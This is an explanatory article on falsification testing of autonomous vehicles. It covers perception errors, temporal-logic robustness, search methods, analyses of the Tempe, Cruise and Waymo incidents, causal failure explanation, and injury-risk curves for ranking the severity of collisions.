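# Severity-weighted falsification: searching for the failures of autonomous systems that matter for their decisions

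## How perception-and-control systems are tested for failures

Falsification is the automated search for a run in which a system breaks a stated requirement. Engineers use it on self-driving cars, aircraft and other machines that steer by their own sensors, mostly in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Severity-weighted falsification also ranks the failures it finds by how bad the outcome is for the vehicle and the people around it, with the worst first. A mistake in a single camera image is therefore weighted by the harm it causes, and some mistakes cause none.

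A car with automatic emergency braking illustrates most of the ideas. It is following another car, which stops abruptly, and the follower must brake in time. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) simulates this scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The cars start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h, and the follower applies its emergency brake whenever its camera system detects an obstacle within 10 metres. The follower is called the ego vehicle because the system under test controls it.

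### From the camera to the brake

A camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) records a frame, a reading at one instant. Perception software turns the frame into a list of objects, each with a type, position and size. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its speed, and a prediction module extrapolates its path. The planner then chooses a manoeuvre, such as braking, and a controller converts it into commands to the brakes, engine and steering. Real systems often skip or merge stages. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's car, for example, a detection within range is enough to trigger the brake.

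In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) describe perception and planning with two equations. Sensing and perception turn the true world W into a perceived world W + E, where E stands for the errors. The planner, which they call the driving policy DP, then produces the response R = DP(W + E). Perception errors therefore affect how the vehicle drives only through the planner, and the same E may change R in one situation but not in another.

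The perception errors that matter most for braking are false negatives, where the system misses a real object, and false positives, where it reports an object that is not there. The system can also assign an object the wrong type or misjudge its position or speed, and any of these errors can grow, shrink or vanish from frame to frame. If the ego vehicle misses the car ahead, it keeps its speed, so it has less road left and must brake harder when detection returns. A false positive makes it brake unnecessarily. Both errors can last many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples from recorded city driving, a phantom object that one tracker followed for 19 seconds and a real vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane that a detector missed for about 16.

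### The standard detection scores

Researchers usually grade perception software on its own, with scores built from precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the software reports). A detector attaches a confidence to each detection, and lowering the minimum confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre on the ground plane. Average precision is computed for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then averaged over those distances and ten object classes to give mean average precision (mAP). The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP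 with five errors measured on the correct detections: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing).

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

The second half of the formula separates two early detectors that had almost the same mAP. PointPillars, which uses lidar, had an mAP of 30.5%, and MonoDIS, which uses a camera, had 30.4%. PointPillars reached an NDS of 45.3% and MonoDIS only 38.4%, largely because MonoDIS misjudged velocities by 1.55 metres per second on average, compared with 0.32 for PointPillars.

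Both scores remain in use; *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), for example, evaluates its detector with them. Neither takes account of the situation. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Caesar and colleagues partly addressed this for trackers by measuring the longest gap in detection, because several short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. This measure still doesn't account for the planner. One planner may cope badly with misclassified objects and well with phantoms, and another the reverse, so Piazzoni and colleagues doubt that any score for perception alone can generalise across planners.

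### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The nuScenes scores come from open-loop tests, which run software on recorded data, so the next frame is the same whether or not the detector found the car ahead. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene it perceives next. If the ego vehicle brakes late, it gets closer to the car ahead, which then fills more of the next image. A closed-loop test can also show whether the planner recovers from missed detections, which an open-loop test cannot. For example, if detection returns after three missed frames, the ego vehicle may simply brake a little harder.

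*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reports a closed-loop test in CARLA on 155 routes that call for braking, each with three random variations of traffic. It counts how often the car fails to brake when it must and how often it brakes hard without cause, and it presents the results as a description of braking behaviour, not of driving safety. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) also tests in closed loop, but replaces the conventional graphics engine with a generative world model, a neural network that produces video of what the front camera would show after each movement of the car. The planner revises its plan every 0.53 seconds. Such a test is only informative if the simulator does not cause failures of its own, so the researchers drove the original human driver's path through the simulation, and this drive completed all 90 test events.

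Papers differ somewhat in how they use the terms open-loop and closed-loop. *PlannerForge* (2026), which uses language-model agents to test motion planners, calls its simulations open-loop because the other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the ego vehicle. The other road users in *Beyond the Benchmark* also follow fixed, recorded paths, but that test is called closed-loop because the planner's choices change its next camera image.

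### A requirement as a number

One complete simulated run, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, is a rollout. Innes and Ramamoorthy's rollouts last 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. A requirement is a condition that the whole rollout has to meet, and a rollout that violates it is a counterexample. To let a computer check requirements, researchers write them in a formal language, most often Signal Temporal Logic, whose formulas describe quantities that vary over time. For the braking car one formula will do:

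□[0,T] (distance to the car ahead ≥ 2 metres)

The box means "always", and the brackets give the period it covers, which is the whole run. The language also has operators for "eventually" and "until". Innes and Ramamoorthy treat any violation of this formula as a crash. They measure from the camera behind the windscreen to the rear of the other car, so the space between the bumpers is smaller than the measured distance.

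Besides a pass or fail, a formula of this kind gives a number, called its robustness, which is the margin by which a rollout meets the requirement (if positive) or violates it (if negative). For a simple comparison such as "distance ≥ 2", the margin at each instant is the distance minus 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" flips the sign.

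Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 15 metres apart. The car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops. The ego vehicle brakes just as hard but starts 0.6 seconds late, because its detector, which processes 20 frames a second, misses the car ahead in 12 consecutive frames.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
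| Distance (m) | 15.0 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance minus 2 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The robustness is +1.0, the smallest number in the bottom row. The ego vehicle therefore met the requirement with a metre to spare, despite twelve false negatives in a row. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness geometrically in its review of the field, as the radius of the widest tube around the recorded signal in which every signal satisfies the requirement.

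### Falsification as optimisation

Once each rollout has a robustness value, searching for a counterexample becomes a minimisation problem. The search varies the simulation's inputs, computes the robustness of each rollout and tries to get it below zero. For the braking car, the search could vary the starting distance (15 to 25 metres), the speed of both cars (15 to 25 metres per second) and the number of frames that the detector misses (up to 12). A simple optimiser changes one input at a time and keeps the change if robustness falls.

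| Run | Starting distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Missed frames | Smallest distance (m) | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 14.0 | +12.0 | starting point |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8.0 | +6.0 | keep |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 13.0 | +11.0 | discard |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 3.0 | +1.0 | keep |
| 5 | 15 | 24 | 12 | 0.6 | −1.4 | counterexample |

With a bare pass or fail, runs 1 to 4 would all look alike and the search would have nothing to go on.

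Practical problems have more inputs and a far less regular robustness function. Since robustness is computed from minimums and maximums, it depends on a single critical instant, and a small change of input can shift that instant from one part of the run to another. The function has kinks and local minima, so falsifiers mostly rely on methods that need no derivatives. Some, such as Bayesian optimisation, fit a statistical model of how robustness depends on the inputs and next simulate inputs where the model predicts low robustness. Simulated annealing uses no model and occasionally accepts a worse candidate to escape a local minimum. Genetic algorithms recombine and mutate the best inputs so far. Planning methods borrowed from robotics inject small disturbances step by step and build a tree of partial runs, so they don't have to simulate every candidate from the beginning.

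A standard benchmark shows how much the choice of method can matter. In it, a simulated car with an automatic gearbox must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes each input with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, a robustness (margin below the limit) of +0.42. Full throttle throughout takes it just past 120, for a robustness of −0.21. Violations are so rare among the possible inputs that random sampling found none in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each, according to the results of a yearly comparison of falsification tools, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). Two established tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, also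 found none. A new tool based on reinforcement learning found a violation in all ten trials, after about 31 simulations on average. Another new tool, GLLMPro, which asks a large language model to propose inputs, found one on its first attempt in every trial.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, whose tool also relies on a language model, attribute such first-shot successes to the names of the inputs and outputs. Their model is given the information that one input is "throttle" and the output is "speed", whereas a numerical optimiser starts with ten anonymous numbers. The advantage seems to fade when the names suggest no obvious cause. On a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, their tool found a violation in one of ten trials, with a limit of 100 simulations. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials. Its limit was higher, but it needed only 39 simulations on average.

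### Perception error models

The search in the table above could set the number of missed frames to any value. A real detector is more likely to miss a car in some conditions, such as when it is far away or behind a lorry, and a simulation has to reproduce that pattern to reveal anything about a real vehicle. One option is to render artificial camera images and run the detector on them. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that rendering and image processing make a simulation take about ten times as much computation. Artificial images also differ from real ones, so a detector's failures in the simulator may not match its failures on the road.

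A perception error model is a statistical model that replaces simulated images. It takes the true scene, which the simulator knows, and returns the scene as the perception system would have perceived it, including mistakes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed replacing sensing and perception in simulations this way, and *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) still calls the approach promising because it offers fidelity and needs little computing power. The argument for it is that the planner receives only a list of objects, not pixels. If the list contains the same errors in the same situations, the planner will respond as it would on the road, and photographic realism adds nothing. This argument does not apply to planners that take camera images directly.

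Innes and Ramamoorthy built their model from a detector trained on KITTI, a collection of real traffic photographs. They recorded which of 37,498 vehicles and other obstacles the detector found, and trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from each obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of concealment. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the network gives the found one the higher chance of detection about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy name two gaps in the model. It never produces a false positive, because the training data cover only real obstacles. It also has no information on weather, time of day or reflections from the road, all of which affect a real camera. Any failure probability calculated with such a model has the same gaps.

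### From control software to learned perception

Falsification with temporal logic developed around control software, which takes a few numerical inputs. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that couples a random sampler to a simulator and to a program that computes robustness, and feeds the result back to the sampler. In a demonstration on a heating system with ten rooms and four heaters, the tool found starting temperatures and an input signal that let a room get too cold, with a robustness of −0.429. Breach, a toolbox from the same years, also monitors Signal Temporal Logic requirements and searches for inputs that violate them.

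Learned perception made the problem harder. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies an emergency-braking car whose camera feeds a neural network. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, and no optimiser can search such a space pixel by pixel. There is also no agreed formal definition of a correct perception system to test against, as there is for a distance or a temperature. The paper therefore divides the search between the perception software and the rest of the car.

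Elimelech and colleagues add that a tester cannot choose sensor inputs freely, because what the camera shows depends on where the car is, which depends on how it has driven so far. They therefore search over environments, meaning everything outside the system that can affect a run, and let the simulator generate the images. They observe that most earlier work dealt with much simpler cases, such as cruise control, fuel control and insulin pumps. The 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmarks are still of this kind. They include gearboxes, a pacemaker and an F-16 that must not hit the ground, and none has a camera.

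ARCH-COMP compares tools by how often they find a counterexample and how many simulations they need. These measures give the same weight to a rollout in which two cars come within 1.9 metres at walking pace as to a collision at 70 km/h. Detection benchmarks likewise count every missed car equally. Detectors make thousands of errors, and a good falsifier can produce thousands of violations, some of which depend on sequences of missed frames that would hardly ever occur on a road. An engineer has time to investigate only a few of these errors and violations, and has to decide which ones matter most.

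## How an error in one frame becomes a hazard, or does no harm

A missed detection changes how a car drives only if the tracker and planner don't compensate for it and the car needs to respond to the object at that time. In the braking example, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart. Each missed frame when the ego vehicle should be braking makes it brake 0.05 seconds later, and it travels one metre in that time. Thirteen missed frames leave the cars 2 metres apart, which just meets the requirement, and a fourteenth violates it.

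The same fourteen misses may do little harm in other situations. If they end before the car ahead brakes, they make no difference, because the ego vehicle would have held its speed anyway. If they begin once the ego vehicle has slowed to 10 metres per second, and it releases the brake whenever the detector reports nothing, each miss adds half a metre to its stopping distance and the cars stop 8 metres apart. If the missed object is a car parked in a side street, the misses don't affect the planner's decisions.

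Trackers cover many of the short gaps in detection. When the detector loses an object, a tracker typically keeps it for a while and moves it forward at its last estimated speed. This works well if the object's speed stays about the same. But if the car ahead starts to brake just after the detector loses it, the tracker keeps moving it forward at 20 metres per second. After 0.6 seconds the real car is 1.4 metres closer than the tracked one and 4.8 metres per second slower, and nothing in the track would make the ego vehicle brake. Engineers can't solve this by having the tracker keep lost objects for longer, because it would also keep phantoms for longer.

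### Why persistence matters as much as accuracy

Innes and Ramamoorthy imagine a detector that finds an obstacle in 99% of frames, at 20 frames a second, in a car that crashes only if the detector misses the obstacle for a full second. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of 20 misses in a row would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and a tester would expect to run about 10⁴⁰ simulations before seeing one crash.

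But frames taken 0.05 seconds apart look almost the same, so low sun or a passing lorry that hides the car ahead in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Suppose a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The first miss still has a probability of 0.01, but each of the other 19 now has a probability of 0.9, given a miss in the frame before. The probability of missing the car for the whole second is therefore 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.0014. The table compares four detectors that are each right in 99% of frames.

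| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average gap (frames) | Probability of missing a given second entirely | How often a gap of a second or more begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | once in more than 10³¹ years |
| 50% | 2 | 0.00000002 | once in 61 days |
| 90% | 10 | 0.0014 | once in 6 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 0.0038 | once in 4 minutes |

Per-frame accuracy alone is therefore a very poor guide to how often a car gets into danger. For the detector in the third row, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% with the same error persistence makes a lost second ten times rarer. Cutting the persistence from 90% to 50% while keeping accuracy at 99% makes it about 70,000 times rarer.

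The last column isn't a hazard rate either, because most gaps begin when nothing dangerous is happening. If gaps occur independently of the traffic, about one hard stop in 740 will begin with a full second of misses from the third detector. That proportion could be much higher if the two are connected, for example because a braking lorry throws up spray.

The 90% is an assumption, but real errors clearly persist. If a detector were 99% accurate and its errors were independent, Kaul and colleagues' 16-second miss would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁴, even at only two frames a second. Innes and Ramamoorthy's perception error model captures part of this persistence, because its misses cluster when the obstacle is far away or half hidden, but it otherwise draws each frame's result independently. It leaves out glare and rain, which also last from frame to frame, so it probably underestimates how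 often long gaps in detection occur.

### Tempe, 2018

An error can also cause harm without a long gap in detection. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, lists how the software classified her.

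| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
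| 1.2 | bicycle | in the Volvo's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

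Unlike the wrong labels, the lost history was not visible in any single frame, because it came from a rule about what to do when a label changed from one frame to the next. The lost history may well have done more harm. Based on the speeds NTSB lists, the Volvo was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. Within its limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. A correct prediction at that point would probably have left enough room to stop, even with the label "bicycle".

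The decision logic also had faults, which made a late but correct detection nearly useless. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause as a precaution against false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

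The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

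### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator deals mainly with what the company told officials, and leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the technical sequence from that report and an accompanying analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

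The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. At 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. After the Nissan struck her, the car lost track of her and then classified her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at once would have avoided contact, according to Exponent, but the car sent its first braking command about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle in the road rather than a tracked pedestrian.

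The car made its worst decision after the impact. The collision software relied on whatever the car had been tracking just beforehand, and the car's own body largely hid the pedestrian from its lidar, so the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The car stopped for about 0.05 seconds and then, with the pedestrian underneath, started to pull over to get out of traffic. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel spin, which triggered a separate fault response that stopped the car.

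Some of the failure was visible in single frames. The car classified the pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds, and although a side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging, the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. But the software inferred the "side impact" from an incomplete history, not from any single frame, and then drove on without waiting for remote staff. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent information to infer that it might have hit someone. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car would have passed a test that looks only for malfunctions.

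### The freeway closures of 2026

Much less is public about why Waymo's driverless taxis kept driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026. In April six of them passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the problem to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a fault in the decision and the second apparently a fault in perception. Waymo doesn't say in the filing which applied to which car. Its software update in June addressed both.

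It did not end the problem. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" to the public. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state gave as reasons that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of Waymo's next recall filings, counts 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury.

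The newspaper adds that eight of the cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. This could be because the detector missed the cones, or because it detected every cone but the car didn't work out that together they closed the lane. Only the detector's mistake would show up in single frames. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said on 20 November that it was still working on a remedy.

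Other Waymo recalls are easier to interpret. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two that the company filed in November, both covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned freeways, and the other followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signal to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The car may have perceived every frame correctly, since the officer really was out of sight. But as in Tempe, it had lost a piece of history it needed, in this case that the order to stop still applied.

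In two more cases, perfect detection would not have prevented the failure, because the cars had plainly detected what mattered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

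### Tracing a failing run back to its causes

Investigators explain a crash largely by asking what would have prevented it. The NTSB, for example, concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a simulation, a tester can check such a claim by changing one thing and rerunning the scene. Two research groups have recently built algorithms on this idea.

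*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to diagnose faults while a robot is running. The software computes six indicators of how well a camera system is working, such as the number of visual features it finds and the sharpness of the image. For each fault on a prepared list, it predicts the indicator values that fault would produce, compares them with the real values, and updates the fault's probability by Bayes' rule. An active version also steers the robot towards views in which the candidate faults would look most different, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

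They tried this on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid, with three possible faults: unwanted rotation, a broken lens and poor lighting. Severity here means the size of the error a fault caused in the perception system's estimates, not how bad the outcome was. When the faults were severe, every method isolated the right one within 0.4 seconds, including a simple set of fixed thresholds. When they were mild, only the active version succeeded. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time and that it is on the list of possible faults. It would probably have been little help in Tempe or San Francisco, where no component had failed.

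*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished run that ended in a crash. It uses the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular past events rather than general tendencies. The paper applies this theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no longer does so if any of them is removed. The set can include only obstacles that the car observed, since one that it never reached cannot have caused the crash. The new run must also end in the same kind of crash, which here means hitting the same obstacle, because otherwise the algorithm might explain a different accident.

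Finding the smallest explanation with certainty requires simulating every subset of the observed obstacles, so each additional obstacle doubles the number of simulations. A guided search can need fewer simulations. It first removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that includes it and whose removal changes the outcome. It then tries the most responsible obstacles first. In tests on 32 crashes, the explanations typically contained two or three obstacles. For tracks with 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search needed a median of 1,152 simulations and the guided search 399, including 200 for estimating responsibility. With only six obstacles, the exhaustive search needed fewer simulations, 64 compared with 237.

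Knowing how to reproduce a crash does not tell an engineer how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't help, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does. They call such a set a necessary explanation: its removal prevents the original crash, and no smaller part of it would do. (Removing the obstacle that the car hit would also work, but that teaches nobody anything, so their experiments rule it out.)

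Necessary explanations help find the smallest change to a scene that would have avoided the crash. In LiteRacer, a simple racing simulator, both this method and random search always found a change that avoided the original crash when given 400 simulations per crash, but this method's changes were much smaller. On one track with 19 obstacles, its average change was 0.42 in the simulator's units, compared with 1.03 for random search and 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. In MetaDrive, a more demanding simulator, no method always succeeded, but this one succeeded most often.

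Removing an obstacle is a crude intervention when moving it slightly might prevent the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore redefines responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is how far the scene has to change to avoid the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. Under the new definition, their values range from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three obstacles that make up the sufficient explanation have the highest values. The new ranking listed complete explanations earlier than the old one in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the other.

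All three studies look for causes in the scenery. To learn which perception errors caused a failure, a tester could instead treat the errors as the elements to remove. For example, say the detector in the braking example misses the car ahead in 16 consecutive frames, and the ego vehicle brakes only in frames with a detection. Any 14 of the misses are enough to violate the 2-metre requirement, which gives 120 sufficient explanations. Correcting any three misses prevents the violation, so each has a responsibility of one third. No single miss accounts for the violation, so it makes more sense to treat the whole gap as one element. That would also keep the search manageable, since a rollout of 100 frames has about 10³⁰ subsets.

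An obstacle gets a high responsibility score if a small change to it would have prevented the crash, whether the car scraped a cone or hit a wall at full speed, so the score does not measure severity. The method also requires rerunning the same scene with everything else unchanged. A simulator allows that, but the result does not establish that the real car would have behaved the same way.

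## How the severity of a failure is defined

Ranking failures requires a measure of how bad each one is. Most falsifiers already compute robustness, but it stops changing at the moment of impact. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the car ahead at 1 metre per second in one rollout and at 15 metres per second in another. The smallest distance is zero in both, so both have a robustness of −2 under the 2-metre requirement. But the second collision involves 225 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

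The margin also doesn't depend on speed before contact. An ego vehicle that rolls slowly to a stop 1 metre behind the other car has a robustness of −1, and so does one that swerves past it at 15 metres per second, missing it by 1 metre. A search needs the margin to find collisions, but it needs another measure to rank them.

Other requirements have the same limit. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, measures how far a car has left the road by the area of its outline that lies outside. Once the whole car is off the road, that area stays the same however far it travels, so the benchmark adds a term for the car's distance from the road. It also has to combine violations over time. Its default score for keeping clear of other vehicles is the deepest intrusion in the run, so a run with many small intrusions is rated as less severe than a run with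 a single deep one. Summing the intrusions can reverse that ranking.

### Speed at impact and change in velocity

Closing speed, the speed at which two road users are approaching each other when they touch, tells the scrape from the crash at once. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, use it as the cost of every collision that their search finds. The simulator already tracks both speeds, so this needs no further model. (Failures that end without contact need another measure, such as how hard the car had to brake.)

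Closing speed leaves out mass, which matters a great deal to the people inside. Crash investigators therefore often use delta-V, the total change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. If two vehicles collide in line and move on together, conservation of momentum gives the size of this change for vehicle 1, in a formula that *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) includes in its review of such measures:

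Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

When two equally heavy cars collide, each car's velocity changes by half the closing speed. If a 1.5-tonne car runs into a 15-tonne lorry, the car's velocity changes by ten elevenths of the closing speed and the lorry's by one eleventh. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) points out that these changes can be calculated from momentum before any crash happens, which makes the calculation suitable for simulations.

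Delta-V is also an incomplete measure of severity. *Experimental and Numerical Assessment of Supporting Road Signs Masts Family*, a study of crashes into roadside masts, notes that it does not account for seat belts, airbags or the time over which the velocity changes. A car whose front crumples slowly is less likely to injure its occupants than a stiff one with the same delta-V.

### From a crash to a probability of injury

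Injury-risk curves turn these speeds into probabilities. They rely on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury, so MAIS3+ means at least one serious injury. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to US crashes from 2010 to 2015. For all types of crash together, a vehicle occupant's probability of a MAIS3+ injury is

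p = 1 / (1 + e^(6.954 − 0.1637 × D))

where D is delta-V in miles per hour. The table applies this formula to the braking example, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart and equally heavy.

| Missed frames | Closing speed at impact (m/s) | Robustness | Energy compared with a 1 m/s scrape | Risk of serious injury per occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | −2 | 16 times | 0.2% |
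| 20 | 8.0 | −2 | 64 times | 0.4% |
| 30 | 12.0 | −2 | 144 times | 0.9% |
| 39 or more | 15.5 | −2 | 240 times | 1.6% |

With fifteen missed frames the cars just touch, and with sixteen they collide at 4 metres per second. In the last row the ego vehicle never brakes. Between the first row and the last, energy rises 15-fold and the risk of serious injury eightfold, while robustness stays the same. If the vehicle ahead is the 15-tonne lorry, the risk to someone in the ego vehicle in the last row is about 14%, nearly nine times the risk when the vehicle ahead is a car and the closing speed is the same.

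These percentages are rough. Wang's sample contains only crashes after which at least one vehicle had to be towed away, and these are worse than average. As a result, the corresponding formula for injuries of any grade gives a 20% chance of injury at a delta-V of zero, which makes it unsuitable for scoring minor collisions. The estimates also depend on which curve is used. Wang's separate curve for rear-end crashes gives a risk of 0.7% instead of 1.6% for the last row. Above about 54 mph (87 km/h), the rear-end formulas give a higher probability of a moderate or worse injury than of any injury at all, which is impossible. Wang attributes such anomalies to small samples, errors in estimating delta-V, and extrapolation, and corrects for them in the tabulated values.

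*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* attributes to Joksch an older rule that sets the probability that a two-vehicle collision kills someone at (Δv / 31.74)⁴, with delta-V in metres per second. Doubling delta-V multiplies this probability by 16. At 15 metres per second the rule gives 5.0%, compared with 2.7% on Wang's curve for the death of a given occupant. The two figures describe slightly different events, but switching from one to the other changes the weight of every serious crash.

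### People outside the car

These curves don't apply to pedestrians, who have no crumple zone to protect them, so researchers use the speed of the vehicle at impact instead. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a person aged 16 or over. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reaches 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h, and the risk of death reaches 50% at 68 km/h.

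Severity also depends on the vehicle's shape. As speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a median-height car and from 11% to 91% for a median-height pickup truck. A taller front strikes the body higher up and is more likely to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path. The same perception error by the same software could therefore lead to failures of very different severity in two different vehicles.

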